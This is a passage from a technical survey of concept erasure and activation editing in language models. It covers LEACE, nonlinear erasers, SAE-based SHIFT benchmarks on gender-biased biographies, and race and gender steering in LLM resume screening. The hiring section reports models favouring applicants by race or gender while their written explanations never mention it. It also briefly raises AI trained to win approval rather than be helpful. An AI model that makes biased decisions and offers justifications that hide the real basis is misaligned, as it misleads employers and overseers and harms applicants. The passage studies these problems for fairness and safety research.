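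Retraining also undid much of the improvement in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, but there gender had remained easy to extract. LEACE left no linear trace of gender in the data as a whole. A retrained classifier can still use differences between women and men within a profession, because LEACE equalises only their overall averages.

LEACE also changed a result from amnesic probing. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Making the average representation the same for all 18 labels takes at most 17 dimensions, and LEACE removed 17. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than by always guessing the most common one. The damage from INLP was greatest at layer 6, while the damage from LEACE was slight until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11.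 An interpretability researcher relying on INLP would therefore have placed BERT's use of grammar in the wrong part of the network, probably because deleting so many dimensions also destroys much else.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

Removing a property from one layer may not keep it out of the next, because later layers can reconstruct it from other information. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer. The method fits LEACE to the first layer's activations, edits them, and passes the edited activations on to the second layer, then repeats the process at each later layer. It works in sequence because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce, so erasers fitted to the unedited model could miss part of the property.

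INLP would not work for this, since the damage would accumulate until the model produced gibberish. LEACE sometimes failed too, because at certain layers the activations grew until the computation broke down. Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector, as when (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) in the example above. The researchers solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have increased, and the blend still guards the attribute.

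They scrubbed parts of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) also prevents linear classifiers from recovering the concept, but uses an orthogonal projection. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

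| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linear part-of-speech information, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. The LLaMA results support this. After scrubbing, however, Pythia 12B predicted worse than a model that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that, so the scrubbing must have disrupted more.

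The researchers did not scrub gender. They called for tests on properties much narrower than parts of speech. They also suggested that scrubbing during training might one day produce networks that never use a protected attribute, but warned that a network trained this way might learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly, in a form that LEACE does not remove.

### Average scores and actual decisions

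Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to statistical parity for every linear predictor. They define statistical parity as equal average scores, which is weaker than equal acceptance rates. If every man scores 0, nine women in ten score −1, and the tenth scores 9, both groups average 0. Yet an employer who accepts everyone above −0.5 takes all of the men and a tenth of the women. Real activations may seldom be so lopsided, but the theorem does not rule out such cases.

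*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) bounds how much a linear yes-or-no classifier's acceptance rates can differ between men and women. It assumes groups of equal size and a stronger kind of guardedness, under which no linear classifier guesses gender with an accuracy above 50% plus some small ε. The acceptance rates then differ by at most 2ε, because the classifier's decisions can themselves be used to guess gender. If it accepts 60% of men and 50% of women, guessing "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected is right 55% of the time. So if no linear classifier can exceed 52%, the acceptance rates can differ by at most four points.

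The bound fails when the classifier chooses among more than two labels. If four clusters of biographies sit at the corners of a square, with women at two opposite corners and men at the other two, both groups' averages lie at the centre. The data are therefore linearly guarded, but a classifier that identifies the corner also reveals the gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios after applying R-LACE. When they trained a classifier to leak gender through its labels, it needed only four to eight labels to reveal nearly all of the gender information. Ordinary classifiers choosing between two professions leaked far less. The experiment shows what an adversary could do with 28 professions, but a classifier trained only to predict profession would not necessarily leak as much.

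### Nonlinear traces

A neural network can recover gender after LEACE almost as well as before. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found that LEACE reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender on Bias in Bios only from 99.4% to 98.6%. On the tweets used in earlier erasure studies, accuracy at predicting race, or more exactly dialect, fell from 88.0% to 84.5%.

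Their own method, LEOPARD, tries to make the two groups' whole distributions match, and not just their averages. It learns an orthogonal projection that minimises a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The similarity of two vectors is close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Matching distributions this way is poor at removing strong linear differences, so the projection worked better when the researchers applied a version of LEACE first.

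The user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep. The table compares three settings of the combined method with KRaM, an earlier nonlinear eraser. The gender and profession classifiers are both neural networks. Guessing would get gender right 53.5% of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 350 dimensions kept | 67.4% | 72.7% | 0.104 |
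| LEACE and LEOPARD, 250 dimensions kept | 59.7% | 70.1% | 0.106 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |

Removing gender almost completely reduced the classifier's accuracy by about a third, and a substantial gap between genders remained. Some of the reduction in the gap may not reflect fairer treatment, because a classifier that recognises fewer people of either gender has less room for a large difference between them. Between 350 and 250 dimensions, gender became harder to predict but the gap did not shrink. On the tweets, LEOPARD had no clear advantage. KRaM reached a gap of 0.066 with 73.9% accuracy, and LEOPARD reached a smaller gap only with lower accuracy.

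How much useful information nonlinear erasure destroys may depend on the model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports that its method preserved more of this information in the representations of more capable models, which separate different properties better. Belrose and colleagues had conjectured that no method could protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves a nonlinear guarantee, but only if the new representation is independent of the attribute, which training has to achieve.

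### Leakage within a diagnosis

Even perfect erasure across a whole population would not give equal opportunity, which compares people who share the same true label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that the two aims conflict whenever the attribute is associated with the task. They study medical privacy, using the case of a hospital that wants to share activations computed from chest X-rays. Others should be able to use the activations to detect a collapsed lung, but not to learn which patients have had a chest tube, which treats that condition.

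Their data consisted of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear score that averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, regardless of the tube, would average 0.88 across images with a tube and 0.11 across images without one. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal, so a linear score must either become useless or treat patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube.

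The same argument applies to biographies. Where most surgeons are men, a useful linear score for "surgeon" that treats men and women alike, both among surgeons and among everyone else, has a higher average for men. No such score exists after LEACE, which may be one reason the TPR gap stayed at 0.158 after retraining. He and colleagues also prove a version of the result for nonlinear methods, so a better eraser would not remove the conflict.

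The researchers compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The attackers know the diagnosis and try to detect the tube.

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
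| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so the edited activations would have seemed safe in a routine check, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still often tell who had a tube. LEACE also treated patients unequally, as expected from the argument, by making collapsed lungs harder for a linear classifier to detect in patients with a tube than in those without. TC-LEACE avoided most of the loss in accuracy but did not stop the nonlinear attacker.

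Part of the linear leakage came from applying the erasers to new images. Only 34 images in each test set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the correction for that group relied on few examples. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the released images, a linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but only 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. An older defence, which subtracts the average difference associated with the attribute from each image, increased leakage, raising a neural network's score within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited activations.

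The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. After LEACE, attackers could still detect an attribute within task classes, with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 depending on the model. TC-LEACE helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated, and across all 85 pairs it did not meet the criterion for improvement that the researchers had set in advance. The choice between the two methods therefore matters most for occupations like nursing and surgery, where one gender dominates.

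### Erasure without demographic groups

The LEACE paper presents fairness and interpretability as equal reasons for erasure and tests the method on both. It argues that linear erasure might suffice even in deep networks, citing work from mechanistic interpretability, including Nanda's finding that a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board linearly.

Later researchers have mostly erased other properties. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines where language models encode whether an answer is correct, which could help a safety monitor flag false statements. In five models, a classifier distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94 before erasure, about 0.5 after R-LACE, and 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds of INLP. The paper takes the R-LACE result as confirmation that detecting correctness requires the directions it had identified. But R-LACE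 is designed to prevent linear classification, so the classifier's drop is expected, and it does not show that the models themselves use those directions when they answer.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE to erase political content from models' representations in a study of how they behave as safety agents. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE outside fairness and safety, to stop a search system from grouping documents by language or source instead of by subject. In a set of Swiss court summaries, the German and French texts formed two clusters before erasure and one afterwards.

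*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain a model's predictions, calls LEACE state of the art but applies it only to a medical dataset, where a symptom can be absent. It describes erasure as ill-defined for a change from one gender or occupation to another. LEACE's theorem does not require an "absent" value, since it treats all classes alike. But the objection has some force when erasure is used to explain predictions, since Canby and colleagues had found that switching a property to its opposite worked better than erasing it with INLP.

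## A gender bias dataset as a test for sparse features

LEACE and its predecessors use examples labelled with gender to learn what to delete. This fails if every professor in the data is a man and every nurse a woman, because the gender and profession labels are then identical, and erasing one property erases the other. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) created this situation with biographies from Bias in Bios and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with it. Marks and Rager then worked with other interpretability researchers to turn the experiment into a benchmark for SAEs.

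### A classifier that learned gender

The researchers kept only the biographies of professors and nurses. The training set contained male professors and female nurses, while the balanced test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose weights they left unchanged.

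The training set does not indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender, and it mostly learned gender. On the balanced set it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

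### Finding and deleting the gender features

Marks and colleagues call their remedy SHIFT, for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming. It has four steps.

1. **Find the features that matter.** The team had trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the combined activations of every layer, with about 600,000 features in all. For each feature they estimated how much the classifier's error on the training set would change if the feature were zero. The error m is −log of the probability given to the correct label. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so they used an approximation:

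   change in m ≈ (0 − a) × (slope of m with respect to a)

   where a is the feature's strength. If a is 2 and each extra unit lowers the error by 0.3, setting the feature to zero raises the error by about 0.6. For more accuracy, they averaged the slope over ten points between a and zero. This is a fast estimate of the indirect effect from the 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2, and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. It left 67 features.

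2. **Judge each feature.** The researchers read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and checked which words it made more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to profession. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In total they marked 55 of the 67 as irrelevant.

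3. **Set the irrelevant features to zero** whenever the model runs.

4. **Retrain the linear layer**, if desired, on the same biased training set.

The table compares SHIFT with several alternatives on the balanced set. Concept bottleneck probing describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 chosen keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The two "skylines" use the balanced set's gender labels to choose which 55 features or neurons to delete. The oracle trains on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

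| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Implied average TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 0.75 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 0.20 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 0.46 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 0.09 |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 0.08 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 0.04 |
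| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | −0.01 |

The paper does not report the last column, but it follows from the gender accuracy G. Let a, b, c and d be the shares of male professors, female nurses, female professors and male nurses whom the classifier recognises. Its answer matches gender when it is right about the first two groups or wrong about the other two, so

G = [a + b + (1 − c) + (1 − d)] / 4

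2G − 1 = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

The right-hand side is the average of the TPR gaps for professors and nurses, each in the direction of the stereotype. SHIFT therefore reduced this average from 0.75 to 0.08, and retraining halved it again. But in the LEACE and subsampling experiments, retraining the last layer brought much of the bias back. The average also does not show differences between female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT without retraining, the classifier recognised 76% of one of these groups and about 93% of the other.

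SHIFT did as well as the feature skyline without using the labels that the skyline needed. The skyline's worst-group figure of 62.9% is probably an error. If the four groups were equal in size, its other two figures imply that no group fell below about 68%. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Outside raters scored the classifier's most influential SAE features at an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and its most influential neurons at 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features harder to understand.

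### Why safety researchers wanted this test

Marks and colleagues chose the experiment because an unintended cue can sometimes predict the training labels perfectly, as when medical images of different conditions come from different hospitals. They also cite a concern about advanced AI that is rewarded for answers people approve of. If every approved answer in training is also a good one, nobody can tell from the training data whether the model has learned to be helpful or to win approval. Open Philanthropy's AI alignment grants supported three of the six researchers.

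Marks (2024) develops this argument in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*. Suppose one classifier tracks whether statements are true and another tracks whether intelligent people believe them. If the two agree on every statement that people can check, we can tell them apart only by examining their internal workings. The dataset of professors and nurses is a simple model of this problem, with profession as the intended cue and gender as the unintended one.

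Marks expects SHIFT to fail in the harder case, because a feature for "true" may look just like a feature for "true according to intelligent people". It might do better at detecting a classifier that uses camera footage to judge whether a vault is secure, since features about cameras should be easier to recognise. Gender is also an easy case, because many of the features respond to pronouns or names.

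A commenter on the post questioned whether SHIFT had worked without data that separate the two cues. The researchers interpreted their features using The Pile, a large text collection that presumably mentions female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the biased biographies alone would probably have been enough, since anyone can recognise a feature that responds only to female pronouns. This is plausible for pronouns but less so for subtler cues.

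### From an experiment to a benchmark

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers who design SAEs have no direct way to tell whether a new one is better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, proposed using SHIFT to compare them. If an SAE separates gender cleanly from profession, deleting its gender features should repair the biased classifier. Their score, spurious correlation removal (SCR), is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

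SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Each A is a profession accuracy on balanced data. The original SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

To automate the judging, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, read what activated each feature and rate its relation to gender and profession. On 60 examples, the model's agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A faster version of the test replaces the judge with a probe trained to predict gender, and deletes the features that contribute most to that probe.

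The faster version needs gender labels, which SHIFT was designed to avoid. It can test whether an SAE separates two known concepts, but it gives little evidence of whether a person could discover an unknown cue. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of SAE metrics, nevertheless made it the usual form of the test. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project, and Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda supervised it.

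Karvonen and Rager's team also introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which ignores gender and uses the biographies only as text about occupations. The team trains one probe per class, such as one for each profession, then deletes the SAE features most important to one probe. If the SAE is good, this should lower that probe's accuracy without affecting the others.

Papers on new SAE designs began to report SCR alongside technical measures. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses the professor and nurse split. It mistakenly says that the benchmark's other dataset, a collection of Amazon reviews, also has gender labels. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR to compare training methods and calls gender a "confounding attribute".

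Scores can be very low. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs and deleted the 20 features most associated with gender. Their best method, boosting, trains each SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct.

| Professions | One larger SAE | Eight SAEs, boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and nurse | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Surgeon and psychologist | 0.037 | 0.045 |
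| Attorney and teacher | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| Architect and journalist | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Boosting scored higher for every pair, although the confidence intervals overlap. But even the best score, 0.066, means that deleting the features achieved only 6.6% of the possible improvement, so the classifier would still be heavily biased. We can learn little about the SAEs themselves by comparing this score with SHIFT's 0.86, because SHIFT deleted more features, at many places in the network, after a person had checked them.

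Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found deeper problems with the score. Chanin, who had helped develop SAEBench, built artificial activations from known features so that an SAE's quality could be calculated exactly. At the usual setting of ten deleted features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deleted features, better SAEs tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one feature for an unwanted cue, so deleting hundreds also removes much that the classifier needs.

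In real SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2, the score sometimes fell during training, even when ten features were deleted. Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. Three months later, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still used SCR and explained it using male professors and female nurses as the example.

### Later results on professors and nurses

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) kept the original experiment and tried to improve on SHIFT. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, they trained the SAEs further on text resembling the biographies to help them learn rarer features. They report that worst-group accuracy without retraining the classifier rose from 76.0% to 88.5%.

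That comparison may be unfair. Muhamed and colleagues used labelled balanced data to choose which features to delete, but their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who relied on human judgement. The 88.5% is also slightly too high to fit their other results. If the groups were equal in size, a profession accuracy of 90.2% and a gender accuracy of 53.4% imply an average of 86.8% across female professors and male nurses, so the worst group's accuracy could not have been higher than that. With a retrained classifier, the specialised SAEs raised worst-group accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 89.5%.

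The most recent results come from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses CircuitLasso, a faster way of finding the relevant features. CircuitLasso fits a linear model that predicts profession from the SAE features of a single layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and deletes those related to gender. On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso with retraining reached 94.2% for profession and 88.7% for the worst group. The table gives results for two larger models.

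| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
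| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. On the largest model, it found the features in 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908, not counting the time a person spent interpreting them. The accuracy figures are less favourable to SAEs than the early ones were. On Pythia, deleting features had produced most of the improvement, but on the Gemma models the classifier remained poor until the researchers retrained it. On Gemma-2-9B, concept bottleneck probing, which uses 20 keywords and no SAE, matched CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy. Several methods also equal or exceed the oracle, so this pair of professions is now of little use for distinguishing good methods from very good ones.

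### From a protected attribute to a spurious signal

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios to show how a recruiting classifier could treat men and women unequally across 28 professions. The SAE papers call gender a "spurious signal", and Yin and colleagues call the task "domain generalization". These terms change the objection to using gender. A spurious signal is a problem because it leads to wrong answers on new data, whereas a decision should not depend on a protected attribute even when it predicts the answer well.

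A classifier that stops using gender becomes more accurate on the balanced test set, because gender and profession are unrelated there. In the full dataset, gender does help to predict profession, so removing it can reduce accuracy, as it did with INLP. Fairness researchers have to decide whether that loss is acceptable, but the benchmark doesn't test this tradeoff.

SCR also doesn't show which groups benefit. One classifier might correctly identify the profession of 85% of people in each of the four groups, while another might do so for 100% of male professors and female nurses but 70% of female professors and male nurses. Both have a profession accuracy of 85% and would receive the same score, although the second has an average TPR gap of 0.30.

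The simplification makes methods easier to compare. Every biography has both labels, so researchers know the intended cue and the unintended one, and the oracle shows roughly what a good classifier can achieve. Teams can compare results directly when they use the same two professions. With saved activations, Karvonen and colleagues could compute their score in seconds. A perfect link between gender and profession also makes the test harder than the partial links in real data would.

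Researchers outside SAE work have simplified the dataset in similar ways. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of how text classifiers learn shortcuts, also pairs a male-typical profession with a female-typical one. The vocabulary of each profession was such a strong clue that the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training biographies to make gender a competitive clue. This suits a study of shortcuts, but the resulting bias is weak evidence of how much a recruiting classifier would rely on gender.

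The main SAE papers report accuracies or SCR scores rather than TPR gaps, and none of them tests equal opportunity. Worst-group accuracy comes closest to a fairness measure, because it shows the classifier's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, but SCR no longer includes it. Muhamed and colleagues list fairness among the possible uses of their method, and Gadgil and colleagues mention the potential to reduce gender bias, but neither paper tests a system that affects people.

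Karvonen and colleagues state that they use concept erasure only to measure progress on SAEs and do not aim to improve it. Other researchers have deleted SAE features to reduce stereotypes, but the benchmark papers offer fairness researchers little they could use in an audit. Reporting the TPR gap for each profession would have taken almost no extra work, since the dataset already contains the gender labels and each gap takes one subtraction.

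## Editing race and gender directions in hiring decisions

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who had helped build the SAE benchmark on professors and nurses, studied hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had language models screen resumes, found that the decisions depended on the applicant's race and gender, and reduced this dependence by editing activations.

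### Real resumes with changed names

The test used 111 real information technology resumes. Karvonen and Marks changed only the names and pronouns on each one, to signal a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked a model whether to interview that person. The groups were therefore equally qualified, so any gap between their interview rates had to come from the model's response to the names and pronouns.

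Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited discrimination either for or against historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check whether a requirement the applicant didn't meet was really necessary. The longest explained why favouring any race would only replace one bias with another.

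These instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, where the average racial gap was below two percentage points in each of four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B recommended interviews for Black applicants 11.6 points more often than for white applicants with the same resumes. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and with one of the instructions the gap reached 14.9 points.

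The substantial gaps all favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted one possible cause, the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page. They also found gaps when they used details about General Motors and Palantir. Mistral favoured Black applicants by 13 points even under the instruction that explicitly warned against favouring any race.

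Asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the answer reduced the racial gap. The paper reports no measurable bias in this condition, but in its appendix, GPT-4o's interview rate is still 3.8 percentage points higher for Black applicants. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the average gaps were between 4.6 and 7.7 points.

Every test with company details included an instruction against bias, so the results cannot show whether the instructions narrowed or widened the gaps. They show only that none of the four instructions reliably removed the gaps.

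### Explanations that omit race and gender

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations, even in conditions where the decisions showed a clear demographic gap. They searched the explanations for keywords and also had GPT-4o review them. An employer could not have relied on reading these explanations to catch the bias.

They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering. In one scenario it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points, and for 63 resumes its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in these cases. One of the resumes described a career in military computing. Claude accepted it from "Tamika Williams", reasoning that her core skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the same resume from "Todd Baker", partly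 because he had not worked at a modern technology company.

Any change of name can alter a borderline decision, so some of the 63 decisions might also have changed between two names of the same race. Borderline cases alone would not produce a consistent advantage for one group, though. Claude's written reasoning gave no sign of that advantage, but this doesn't show that Claude was hiding a motive. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more reliable on tasks that a model can only do by working through the steps. A model can judge a resume without working through steps and write a plausible justification afterwards.

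In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) partly replicated these findings with seven models and the same collection of resumes. They had a language model propose factors that might affect a decision, altered the resumes to vary each factor, and checked whether the models' explanations cited it. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black applicants, usually without citing gender or race as a reason. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the original study, perhaps because all the models had to explain their decisions.

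Their standard for calling a factor unmentioned was looser, since a model could cite the factor in up to 30% of the decisions that the factor changed. Grok 4.1 Fast was a clear exception. It often commented on applicants' likely race, and it mentioned one racial factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Whether explanations reveal a bias therefore depends on the model, so an employer still has to compare decisions to check for one.

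### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks edited the models with affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose had developed to control whether a model refuses a request (*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, 2024). Belrose had also led the work on LEACE.

To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks used invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which earlier researchers had generated with a language model to test for discrimination. At each layer they averaged the activations for the two racial groups, giving r₊ and r₋. They then divided the difference by the standard deviation σ of each number in the activations:

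d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ keeps a few numbers with a very wide range from dominating the direction. Scaling d to length 1 gives u, and the target b is the midpoint between the two groups along u:

b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model reads a resume, the edit moves every activation vector v to this midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose the group averages lie at −2 and 4 along u, so the target is their midpoint, 1. An activation at 3.5 moves by −2.5, and one at −1 moves by +2, so both end at 1. The edit changes activations only along u. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for gender, and applied both corrections at every position in the text and in every layer. An employer wouldn't need to know an applicant's race or gender to use the edit, because the formula is the same for everyone.

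The older alternative, also used in INLP, sets the projection to zero, as if b were always 0. In the example this does little harm, because zero also lies between the two groups. But if the groups average 40 and 46, moving an activation from 45.5 to the midpoint of 43 changes it by only −2.5, while setting it to zero changes it by −45.5, far from the values the model normally computes. When Marshall and colleagues set the refusal direction to zero in a model called Hermes Eagle, it produced strings of digits and word fragments. With affine editing, it wrote fluent text. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that zeroing the race and gender directions left Gemma-3 models, which have unusually large activations, unable to give valid answers.

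In the original version of the method, a user chooses a number α that determines how strongly the concept remains:

v′ = v − (v · u) u + (r₋ · u) u + α(r₊ − r₋)

Here u points along r₊ − r₋, without the division by σ. Setting α to 0 moves the activation to one group's average, and setting it to 1 moves it to the other's. Neither group should be the default for a protected attribute, so ½ is the natural choice.

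The version of the edit used for hiring doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, which requires the two groups to have equal average activations. Dividing by σ usually turns u slightly away from r₊ − r₋, the difference between the averages, so part of that difference remains after the edit. The evidence that the edit works is therefore experimental.

### Smaller gaps and different interview rates

The table shows the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for white applicants, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means white applicants had the higher rate. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to check for damage to the models.

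| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With details, after editing | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.48 |

Across all the tests, the average race and gender gaps after editing were below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Results for individual instructions varied more. With Gemma-3 12B and the instruction about unnecessary requirements, women were 3.6 points ahead before the edit and 5.4 points ahead after it.

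The edit also worked on resumes without names. Karvonen and Marks removed personal details from the resumes and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured applicants from Georgetown and Emory by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. A college may also signal prestige or location, but Karvonen and Marks had computed the race direction from texts that did not involve these colleges. The fact that editing this direction still changed the decisions suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

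Closing the gap affected applicants very differently depending on the model. With Mistral, the interview rate for Black applicants fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for white applicants hardly changed. With Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose, from 58.6% to 67.1% for Black applicants and from 48.3% to 66.9% for white applicants. The paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain why Gemma accepted more people from both groups. The edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer would need to check whether it still chose suitable people. This experiment cannot show that because nobody had recorded which applicants deserved an interview.

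Stronger edits can cause larger losses in accuracy. *DSO* (2025) presents a steering method for models that process both images and text, and tests it on tasks that include hiring. In one test, which required identifying whom a pronoun referred to, the strongest setting nearly eliminated a model's stereotyping but lowered its accuracy on unambiguous cases by 16 points. A weaker setting preserved accuracy and still reduced bias.

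### A larger race subspace that transferred poorly

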